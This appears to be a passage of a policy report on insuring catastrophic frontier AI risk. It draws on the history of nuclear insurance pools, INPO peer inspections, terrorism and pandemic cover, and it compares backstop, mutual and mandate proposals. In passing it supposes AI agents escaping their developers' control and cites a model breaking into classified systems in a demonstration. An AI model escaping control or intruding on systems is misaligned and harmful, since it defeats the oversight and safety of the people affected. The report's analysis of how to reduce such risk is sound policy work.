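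The pools had few staff and borrowed inspectors from their members. These inspectors needed special training, and qualified people were scarce, so the pools budgeted 5% of the premium for inspections instead of the usual 3.5%. Under the separate policies for damage to the plant itself, the insurer could suspend cover immediately if an engineer found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service (McClure, *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, 1968). By 1980 the pools' successor, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), had its own engineering department, which inspected power plants periodically to protect the pools' money (*Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, 1980).

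The insurers also made sure one accident could not cost them more than they had promised. Members had to pass all their reactor business to the pools, because earlier voluntary pools had attracted only the risks members didn't want and had lost money. Insurers then excluded nuclear damage from almost all their other policies. American Nuclear Insurers' *About ANI* explains that these exclusions protect insurers from paying several times for one event, which lets them commit as much as possible to the pool. Because a court might count one leak as several accidents, the pools also replaced the usual limit per accident with a single limit for the whole life of each policy. Insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies too, but they have no comparable pool for the catastrophic risk.

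### The first prices

Butler admitted that pricing was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants". For a 1957 government study, some experts put the yearly chance of a serious accident at a large reactor at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, while others thought it too uncertain to quantify. The study's estimates of property damage from a complete meltdown ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion.

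The pools looked at other valuable things that rarely suffered losses, such as ocean liners and New York's suspension bridges, but learned nothing conclusive. They also looked at stand-by loans, in which a bank promises to lend money if the customer needs it. Banks charged 0.25% to 0.5% a year for this promise, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools' quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000.

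The underwriters compared reactors by scoring each one against an imaginary reactor on five factors: type, use, power, location and containment (the structure meant to keep radiation in). The score determined the price of the first $1 million of cover, and a fixed scale set the price of the rest. The table gives the figures for the most expensive reactor they had quoted for by 1959.

| Layer of cover | Yearly price per $1 million | Yearly price of the layer |
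|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Next $4 million | $28,000 | $112,000 |
| Next $5 million | $11,200 | $56,000 |
| Next $10 million | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Next $20 million | $2,800 | $56,000 |
| Last $20 million | $1,400 | $28,000 |
| Total: $60 million | | $364,000 |

The pools set aside about 70% of premiums for claims. In the last layer, that was $980 per $1 million of coverage, enough to pay for a total loss about once in 1,000 years, or 100 times as often as the most pessimistic estimate in the government's study. The insurers may not have expected accidents that often. Butler explains that underwriters have to charge something for putting a large sum at risk, however remote the danger. Most of the premium for the $10 billion AI policy in the previous section likewise paid for capital.

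This casts doubt on Trout's claim that insurers estimated the risk of nuclear accidents more accurately than the government did. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But a high premium can reflect the cost of capital as well as the expected number of accidents. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so insurers may already have raised their prices in response. At a rate of one in 400, one of today's 94 American reactors would suffer core damage about every four years. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, so either reactors have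 become much safer or the figure was too high.

### Refunds and slow learning

Because the pools couldn't know the right price, they kept about 70% of each premium in a reserve and promised to refund, after ten years, whatever they hadn't needed for claims. Customers paid $357,000 in 1958 and got $241,000 back in 1968, because liability claims over the pools' first decade or so had cost only about $112,000. The reserve had meanwhile grown to nearly $12 million. If a large accident had used it up, the pools' members would have had to pay the remaining claims.

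The pools worked hard to charge similar reactors similar prices, but McClure conceded in 1968 that they still couldn't tell whether their premiums were too high or too low overall. An underwriter of frontier developers would probably have the same difficulty.

The pools that insured damage to the nuclear plants themselves had more claims, but still no catastrophe. By the end of 1971, they had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses, and many policies had limits of $100 million. The pools asked five actuaries how much this good record should lower prices (McClure, *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*).

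The actuaries allocated half of the expected losses to catastrophes, which they defined as the part of any loss above $5 million. Data on large fires suggested a smaller share, but the engineers and underwriters thought that the danger of contamination justified more. The actuaries then decided how much weight to give to the absence of catastrophes so far:

> weight = P ÷ (P + $500 million), where P is the premiums earned over the past 20 years

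With $47 million in premiums, the weight on the pools' own loss record is about 9%, which the actuaries' table rounded to 10%. The pools therefore kept 90% of their original allowance for catastrophes, even though they had never had one. A frontier AI insurer could use a similar rule to avoid cutting its price after a few quiet years. The actuaries chose the $500 million figure by judgement, because they wanted to see much more premium before relying on the record.

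### Who paid, and who made reactors safer?

The insurers could accept this uncertainty because they could lose no more than $60 million per reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government would pay the next $500 million, and nobody would be liable for damage beyond the combined $560 million. The pools also agreed to handle claims on the government's portion in return for their expenses and an hourly rate.

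Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the main source of money for a large accident. Each would pay up to $158 million per reactor towards the damages from an accident at any plant, or about $15 billion in all, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Congress would decide what to do about losses beyond that. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at $16.3 billion, including the insurers' layer and a possible surcharge on the owners. Subtracting the owners' contributions and the surcharge leaves roughly $500 million, or about 3% of the total, for the insurers. Trout says that their maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, adjusted for inflation, though he takes their declining use of reinsurance as a sign of growing confidence.

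Utilities therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. They also learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could damage the whole industry. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, *Changing Business as Usual*).

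INPO visits each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third are its own inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities just for that inspection. They spend two weeks at the plant and three to four weeks on preparation and reports. INPO's president then reads out the grades, from 1 (best) to 5, at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives. Anyone whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, which helps it attract inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites.

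Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers the utilities for damage to their own plants. It aims to hold enough money to pay two claims at the full policy limit. NEIL gets much of its technical judgement from INPO, a peer-review body that was created by the utilities rather than their insurers. NEIL's staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies, and NEIL charges less for plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

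The commission thinks INPO has helped make plants safer. Since the 1980s, plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns and workers have received less radiation. But the regulator was also inspecting plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, let alone to cheaper insurance. The insurers had been inspecting reactors for about two decades before the Three Mile Island accident, but did not prevent it.

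INPO also depends on the power of the regulator, the NRC. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. In 1988, after harsh criticism from INPO, several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

### Terrorism after 11 September 2001

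Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Trout describes the attacks as a risk insurers entirely failed to foresee, but also notes that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had prompted little reaction. Insurers therefore failed to foresee the scale of the 2001 attacks, but they knew about terrorism and still charged nothing to cover it, as many now do with silent AI cover.

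According to Trout, the September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. The danger to O'Hare can hardly have increased that much in a few months. Insurers had lost much of their capital and were trying to price a risk they had ignored.

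Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would similarly withdraw cover after an AI catastrophe. They say the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it slowed the economy and insurers withdrew. That figure depends on a chain of events that nobody can price with confidence, but what happened in 2001 suggests that insurers may withdraw just when customers most want cover.

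Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. In return, after a large attack, the government pays most of an insurer's losses above a threshold, without charging a premium in advance. As in nuclear power, insurers accepted a risk they couldn't estimate well once someone else had agreed to bear most of the extreme losses.

Terrorism is harder to price than a reactor accident in one respect, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose two office towers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack a year, and the owner of one installs barriers. If the attackers switch to the other tower, the first tower's risk drops to almost nothing and the second's rises to nearly 2 in 1,000. An insurer that covered both towers and gave a discount for the barriers would collect less premium for the same total risk.

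Terrorism models combine experts' opinions about which targets attackers prefer with engineering estimates of the damage a bomb would do. Engineers can test the damage estimates, but attacks are too rare to test much of the rest of the model. Trout reports that a market for these models developed after 2001 and that insurers vary their prices at least by sector. Underwriters reportedly have great doubts about the models but consider them better than nothing.

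Something similar could happen with AI misuse. If one developer tightened its safeguards, some attackers would move to a competitor's model. An insurer covering only the first developer would face less risk, but one covering both might see little change in its total risk until the second developer tightened its safeguards too.

### Pandemics

Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years before COVID-19, using data from past epidemics, and European rules required them to hold capital for one. According to Trout, they coped fairly well. But businesses lost money mainly because of lockdowns, which a model of deaths does not predict. Insurance designed for such losses existed before 2020, but few companies bought it, and governments supported many businesses with public money. Insurers still suffered heavy losses on ordinary business interruption policies, partly because courts found that some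 of these covered the pandemic when the insurers thought they had excluded it.

Trout concludes from his case studies that insurers price risks competently once they recognise them, and fail when a risk hasn't occurred to them. COVID-19 complicates this distinction, because insurers knew that a pandemic was possible but not which of their policies would have to pay. An AI insurer might similarly have a good estimate of the chance that somebody uses a model to attack a power grid, but overlook the claims from all the shops and factories that lose electricity.

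### How closely does frontier AI resemble nuclear power?

Nuclear power and frontier AI both have few operators, and a severe accident at one operator could damage the reputation of its whole industry. Trout thinks an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would do this. Frontier developers already learn from each other's failures to some extent, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. Peer inspections like INPO's would make this more systematic.

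But AI changes much faster. The five factors that determined the price of insuring a reactor hardly changed once the plant was running, so an insurer could learn a lot from an inspection every two years. A frontier developer may release new models only weeks apart, and an INPO inspection takes five to six weeks, so the developer could replace a model before inspectors finished their report on it. Inspectors would do better to focus on what changes more slowly, such as how quickly staff detect an escape and who has the authority to stop a training run. INPO's inspectors already look at staff training, management and safety culture as well as equipment.

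Nuclear insurers could also use physics to get some idea of severity. A reactor's power was a fair measure of how much damage it could do, and its distance from a city affected how many people it could harm. Estimates still varied enormously, but underwriters could tell that a small research reactor was less dangerous than a large power station. A score on an AI capabilities test is a much weaker guide, because the damage also depends on what the model can access and who is using it.

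AI developers would also find it harder to share information, because they compete for the same customers. Most utilities served their own regions, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. INPO removes the plant's name before it circulates a lesson to the industry, but there are so few frontier AI developers that the others could often guess which one had the accident.

The nuclear insurers could also learn from a government that had run reactors itself and wasn't buying insurance from them. Insurers of frontier AI would depend heavily on information from the developers whose premiums they were setting, because developers know the most about their own models.

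## Who could supply the expertise for a state backstop?

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers might lack both the capacity and the expertise to cover an AI catastrophe. Under a state backstop, the government would supply the capacity for the largest losses, but it would still need the expertise to judge how likely a loss is and whether a developer's safeguards work. Private companies build frontier AI models, so the government would have to get that expertise from outside.

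It would need that knowledge to set a premium. Suppose a government agrees to pay the part of an AI disaster between $20 billion and $50 billion. If the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the promise costs taxpayers $30 million a year on average. If the chance is 1 in 100, it costs $300 million. A government could avoid estimating the chance by charging everyone a flat fee. The American fund for oil spills does roughly this, through a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

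The government would also have to check that developers meet its conditions. If it required a developer to detect an escaped agent within an hour, for example, someone would have to run a drill to test this, and repeat it when the developer released a new model.

Refusing cover is harder still. Trout and colleagues point out that a government cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a disaster without help. A developer that was refused a backstop would therefore still have an implicit one, without paying for it. Refusal would constrain developers only if the law barred them from operating without cover. The official who decided on cover would then, in practice, decide who may build frontier AI.

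### What has been proposed, and what governments have done

Some people in the industry have called for an American liability backstop, according to the Hindustan Times. Trout and colleagues make the fullest proposal in the last part of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They suggest that private investors and companies bear the first losses from an AI catastrophe and that the government pay the excess.

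| Source of money | What it would add | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers and reinsurers | Experience with claims and a first layer of cover | They cannot supply most of the money |
| A mutual owned by frontier developers | A larger layer, shared safety research and pressure from competitors | Developers would have to cooperate |
| Catastrophe bonds | Money from investors outside the insurance industry | Expensive, and somebody still has to assess the risk |
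| Government | Cover for losses nobody else can pay | Moral hazard if the terms are too generous |

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond put their money in a trust and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. This cover is expensive because the full payout sits in the trust, and it makes up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Some economists hope the bond's price would show how large investors think the risk is. But investors know far less about frontier models than developers do, so the price might mostly reflect someone else's assessment.

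Trout and colleagues would also change the liability rules. If a catastrophe bankrupted one developer, the others could have to pay the remaining damages, giving each a reason to watch the rest. Developers could also be strictly liable for certain disasters, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

In return for the backstop, the government could charge premiums and require security measures and transparency. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. No private evaluator could produce these scores. Trout and colleagues cite the head of the National Security Agency, who told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during a demonstration.

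Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts a backstop third among four proposals:

1. The government would set up a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones.
2. Federal and state officials would review AI exclusions, map the resulting gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
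3. Congress would prepare a layered backstop modelled on nuclear insurance, with public money above the industry's own.
4. Governments would license independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against measurable standards.

Allen puts the database first because a backstop designed without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". He also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies one. Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled the day before a hearing in New Jersey's Supreme Court.

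The database would help with ordinary losses more than with catastrophes. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation dominates the incidents, and much of the litigation concerns intellectual property. RAND identifies five ways in which AI could cause accumulation losses across different types of insurance. A government could use this evidence to decide which ordinary risks private insurers can carry, but misinformation incidents and copyright suits would give it little basis for pricing cover against a biological attack.

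*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the American government start without such data by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would be guesses, but officials could see where insurers disagreed and ask why. They would also learn who was good at this work before promising any money.

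In a similar proposal, the think tank FDD (2025) wants Congress to create limited federal reinsurance for cyberattacks when it renews the terrorism insurance programme, which expires in 2027. FDD (2026) attributes part of the gap in cyber cover to accumulation risk. Under the proposal, the government would later recover what it had paid, at "virtually no cost to the taxpayer". Recovering the money would be much harder after an AI catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

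As of December 2026, no government appears to have created a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Existing terrorism programmes might pay for some of them. The American programme applies to cyberattacks that the government certifies as terrorism, so it could cover a terrorist's use of a model, but probably not a model that escaped by itself. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration embraced legal liability in October as a way to enforce AI safety, which raises the question of who will pay. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, competing bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon.

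China has gone further in using insurance to promote AI. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI, with a national system of risk reserves and three pilot regions. CSIS describes the aim as faster adoption, which is different from paying for a catastrophe or making one less likely.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout wants a government to require frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance because he thinks the right kind of insurer would make them safer. He argues that, in theory, the threat of lawsuits should make an uninsured developer spend the right amount on safety, but several things weaken that incentive. The developer cannot pay more than it owns, so it can ignore damage beyond that. It may also expect a government rescue. It is competing for customers, its rivals benefit from safety research it pays for,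 and its founders may be overconfident.

Insurance adds moral hazard, which grows with the policy's limit. The Institute for Law & AI points out that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from any further reduction in risk. The insurer can counter moral hazard by leaving the developer with part of the loss, inspecting the developer, charging more for bad safeguards, or refusing coverage. These measures have to outweigh the moral hazard for insurance to reduce risk overall.

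Trout expects the largest gains where other incentives are weakest, in catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. He finds some support in studies of pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, or at best slightly more careful. Cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. However, oil tanks change much less than AI models, and their faults are easier for inspectors to recognize.

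Not every insurance requirement would have this effect. Trout first considers a broad, shallow requirement, under which many developers and users of AI must carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Several insurers would probably offer it. They would compete for customers, perhaps charge too little, and adjust their prices as claims came in. With so many small customers, they could not afford to examine each one closely. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own, so no outsider would check their work.

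His preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer not wholly owned by that developer. Insurers could not exclude the named risks.

Hardly anyone would sell such a policy today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects no offers much above $500 million. The obstacle is supply more than price, since even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

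Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual. The mutual would return any surplus to the developers, and their engineers could work for it on loan, as happens in the nuclear industry. If the developers could not agree, the government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that it can force insurers to join. The pool would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses, but Trout considers it a good second choice.

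Dattani (2026), Trout's colleague at AIUC, also argues for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. AIUC did not pay for Trout's research, but it sells AI standards and assessments and could gain a lot of business from either plan.

### Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers make good regulators. Their article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length, describes insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, or helped customers avoid lawsuits with paperwork instead of better safety.

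Competition partly explains this. If an insurer spends $1 million showing a developer how to contain its agents, the developer becomes a better risk, and a competitor that spent nothing can offer it a lower premium. An insurer that expects to lose the customer has little reason to spend the money. Trout replies that a single specialised insurer would not have this problem, and cites research on Swiss housing insurance which found that monopolies invest more in preventing losses. A mandate would also stop developers from dropping their cover once they became safer.

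Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles among insurers' tools for making customers careful, because a deductible is simply the uninsured part of a loss, which the customer pays. Trout accepts that they have a point but thinks even a small deductible can change behaviour. That may be true of drivers and patients, but a developer with over $100 billion in cash would hardly notice a $10 million deductible.

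They also give the example of an insurer that hides evidence instead of reducing harm. Trout's answer is strict liability, because a developer that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less from destroying evidence of its carelessness.

These replies are fairly strong, but making them means conceding much of the criticism, since they support a monopoly that a government would create with a mandate and new liability rules. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite good at reducing losses, so the two sides disagree less about a nuclear-style insurer than about the competitive market in which Armilla, AIUC and Testudo now work. If a monopoly misjudges the risk, there is also no competing insurer whose different estimate might expose the mistake.

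Trout also takes seriously the worry that effective private regulation would leave governments with no reason to build their own expertise. He answers that private regulation and government expertise can support each other, since private rules work better when companies fear government intervention. But a government that relied entirely on the insurer would not know when to intervene.

Abraham has since become more optimistic about the insurance market. CSIS reports that in May 2026 he and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risk, though most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some catastrophes.

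### Four arrangements compared

A government could get its technical judgement from specialist insurers, a developers' mutual, a pool led by a large reinsurer, or its own staff and the evaluators they hire. The table compares them for a $50 billion loss. The sums for the mutual and the pool are assumptions, because neither exists.

| Arrangement | Skill | Access to models | Money at stake | Independence from developers |
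|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist insurers hold the first layer | Good at testing and auditing ordinary AI products | What the contract allows | Up to $50 million | Fairly high |
| Developers' mutual with borrowed engineers | Best knowledge of frontier models | Potentially the best | Perhaps $2 billion to $20 billion | Low |
| Pool led by a reinsurer | Good at pricing catastrophes, but would need to hire AI scientists | What the contract allows | Perhaps $500 million | High |
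| Public staff with outside evaluators | Depends on whom they can hire | What the law requires | None of their own, but billions of taxpayers' money | High if the state chooses the evaluators |

**Specialist insurers** could start soonest, though they would have to hire the scientists and security experts they now lack. Their independence could also suffer, because an agency with five frontier developers as customers would lose a fifth of that business by refusing one.

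**A mutual** would have the people who know most about frontier models. But it might have less access to developers' information than this suggests, because OpenAI would not want an engineer on loan from Anthropic to see its training methods. The mutual could hire permanent staff and bar them from returning to a developer for some years, but it would then lose some of the current knowledge that borrowed staff bring.

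**A reinsurer's pool** would have less reason to please developers because they would be a small part of its members' business. The American nuclear pool adjusts each plant's premium after inspecting it. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree with the regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index. This suggests that insurers can learn to judge an unfamiliar technology, although all three may have missed the same danger. In an AI pool, most members would probably follow the lead reinsurer's opinion, so the government would be relying on one team.

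**Public staff** could use legal powers to demand access to AI systems, and could run classified tests. But Trout expects a government agency to find frontier AI as hard to assess as insurers do, because the experts work for the developers. Officials also have none of their own money at stake, and may face political pressure to approve a national champion.

A draft bill in Congress shows how officials might get the expertise from outside government. Under the Great American AI Act, which two representatives released in June 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive $100 million a year and would license verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one within a year and again every six months. The verifiers would see unredacted material and report any serious weakness, and the Center could order extra audits after a major change to a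 model. Connecticut has already passed a smaller, voluntary pilot, with up to five licensed verifiers from July 2027.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Allen replies in the CSIS paper that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state schemes would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's paper. A licence would deter outright fraud, but a verifier that wants to be hired again in six months would still have a reason to be lenient. The government could avoid this by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on developers.

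### How much of the loss should the assessor bear?

Weil would rather rely on insurers because their own money is at stake, but their incentives depend on how much. Suppose an insurer with a $50 million limit expects a claim for its full limit once in 20 years, and a $50 billion catastrophe once in 1,000 years. Its expected loss is $2.5 million a year. Catastrophes account for only $50,000 of that, because the insurer would pay at most $50 million for one, so it will sensibly spend its time on the claims that make up the other 98%.

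Suppose, again with invented figures, that an inspection programme costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the $50 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The total expected loss falls by $25 million a year, so the programme is well worth its cost. The table shows how much of that $25 million each insurer would save.

| Insurer's share of a $50 billion loss | Yearly saving | Would it pay for the programme? |
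|---|---|---|
| $50 million (0.1%) | $25,000 | No |
| $2 billion (4%) | $1 million | No |
| $10 billion (20%) | $5 million | Just breaks even |
| $20 billion (40%) | $10 million | Yes |

The share at which an insurer breaks even is:

> cost of the programme ÷ reduction in expected loss = $5 million ÷ $25 million = 20%

This result depends on the original chance of the loss, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 100, a 2% share, or $1 billion, would be enough. The $2 billion insurer in Trout's plan would pay for the programme only if the chance were at least 1 in 200. At a lower chance, it might still pay if the same inspections also prevented smaller losses. Trout has heard from people in the industry that insurers pay much more attention to policies above about $100 million, but even that may be far too little attention for a $50 billion loss.

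No single insurer is likely to accept a $10 billion share, but five developers could cover it by forming a mutual and committing $2 billion each. They could promise to pay after a disaster, as nuclear plant owners do, but a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI might leave several of them short of money at once. The mutual would be safer if it collected part of the money in advance.

Even bearing a large share of losses would not make the mutual strict enough. Suppose the mutual bears 40% of any loss and the government bears the rest. Each of five equal members could save $100 million a year by dropping a safeguard, which would add $150 million to the expected annual loss. If one member drops it, the mutual's expected claims rise by $60 million. The other four members pay $48 million of that, so they have good reason to catch the violation. But if all five drop it, each saves $100 million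 and pays only $60 million more to the mutual, for a gain of $40 million each, while the government's expected cost rises by $450 million.

The mutual would therefore be good at policing one careless member but bad at setting standards that cost every member money. Trout similarly recognises that a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep the whole industry's standards low if courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Strict liability would remove that motive but not the temptation to leave losses to taxpayers. In the example, dropping the safeguard would be profitable unless the mutual had to bear at least two-thirds of the loss.

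The government could instead charge each member for the risk it leaves to taxpayers. A member that dropped the safeguard would then pay $90 million more for its backstop, which would more than cancel the $40 million gain. The government could borrow the mutual's engineers for many technical questions, but to set this charge it would need its own staff to notice that the safeguard was gone and estimate how much it had reduced the risk to taxpayers.

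Paying for inspections would be cheaper than forcing small insurers to carry huge losses. In the example, an insurer with $2 billion at stake would be willing to contribute up to $1 million to the $5 million programme. The government could pay the other $4 million and save far more than that in expected losses. According to Bloomberg Law, insurance might be largely irrelevant after harm on a civilisational scale, so public money for inspections could matter more than the promise to pay for losses.

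### A duty to report

Officials would also need to hear about problems that the first-layer insurer has found but has little reason to pursue. For example, an insurer might learn that a developer took a week to trace an escaped agent, decide that a $50 million policy was still profitable, and not report the delay to anyone.

A law could require the insurer or mutual to send the government its inspection results, refusals of cover and near misses. Developers would have to report serious incidents directly to the government, so that the insurer could not filter them. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS. Officials could compare the two sets of reports, and a developer with many incidents but no problems found in inspections would deserve closer scrutiny.

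However, a company must not lose its insurance for reporting a safety problem. The Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny executives cover because of a safety problem reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. He meant this to give the agreement force, but it would also give staff a reason not to write the problem down. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who report a near miss get some protection from punishment, and they and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year.

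An AI law could likewise protect honest reports and punish concealment. If a developer had hidden a problem, cancelling its backstop would hurt the victims most. The government could instead pay the victims and then recover as much of the money as the developer could repay.
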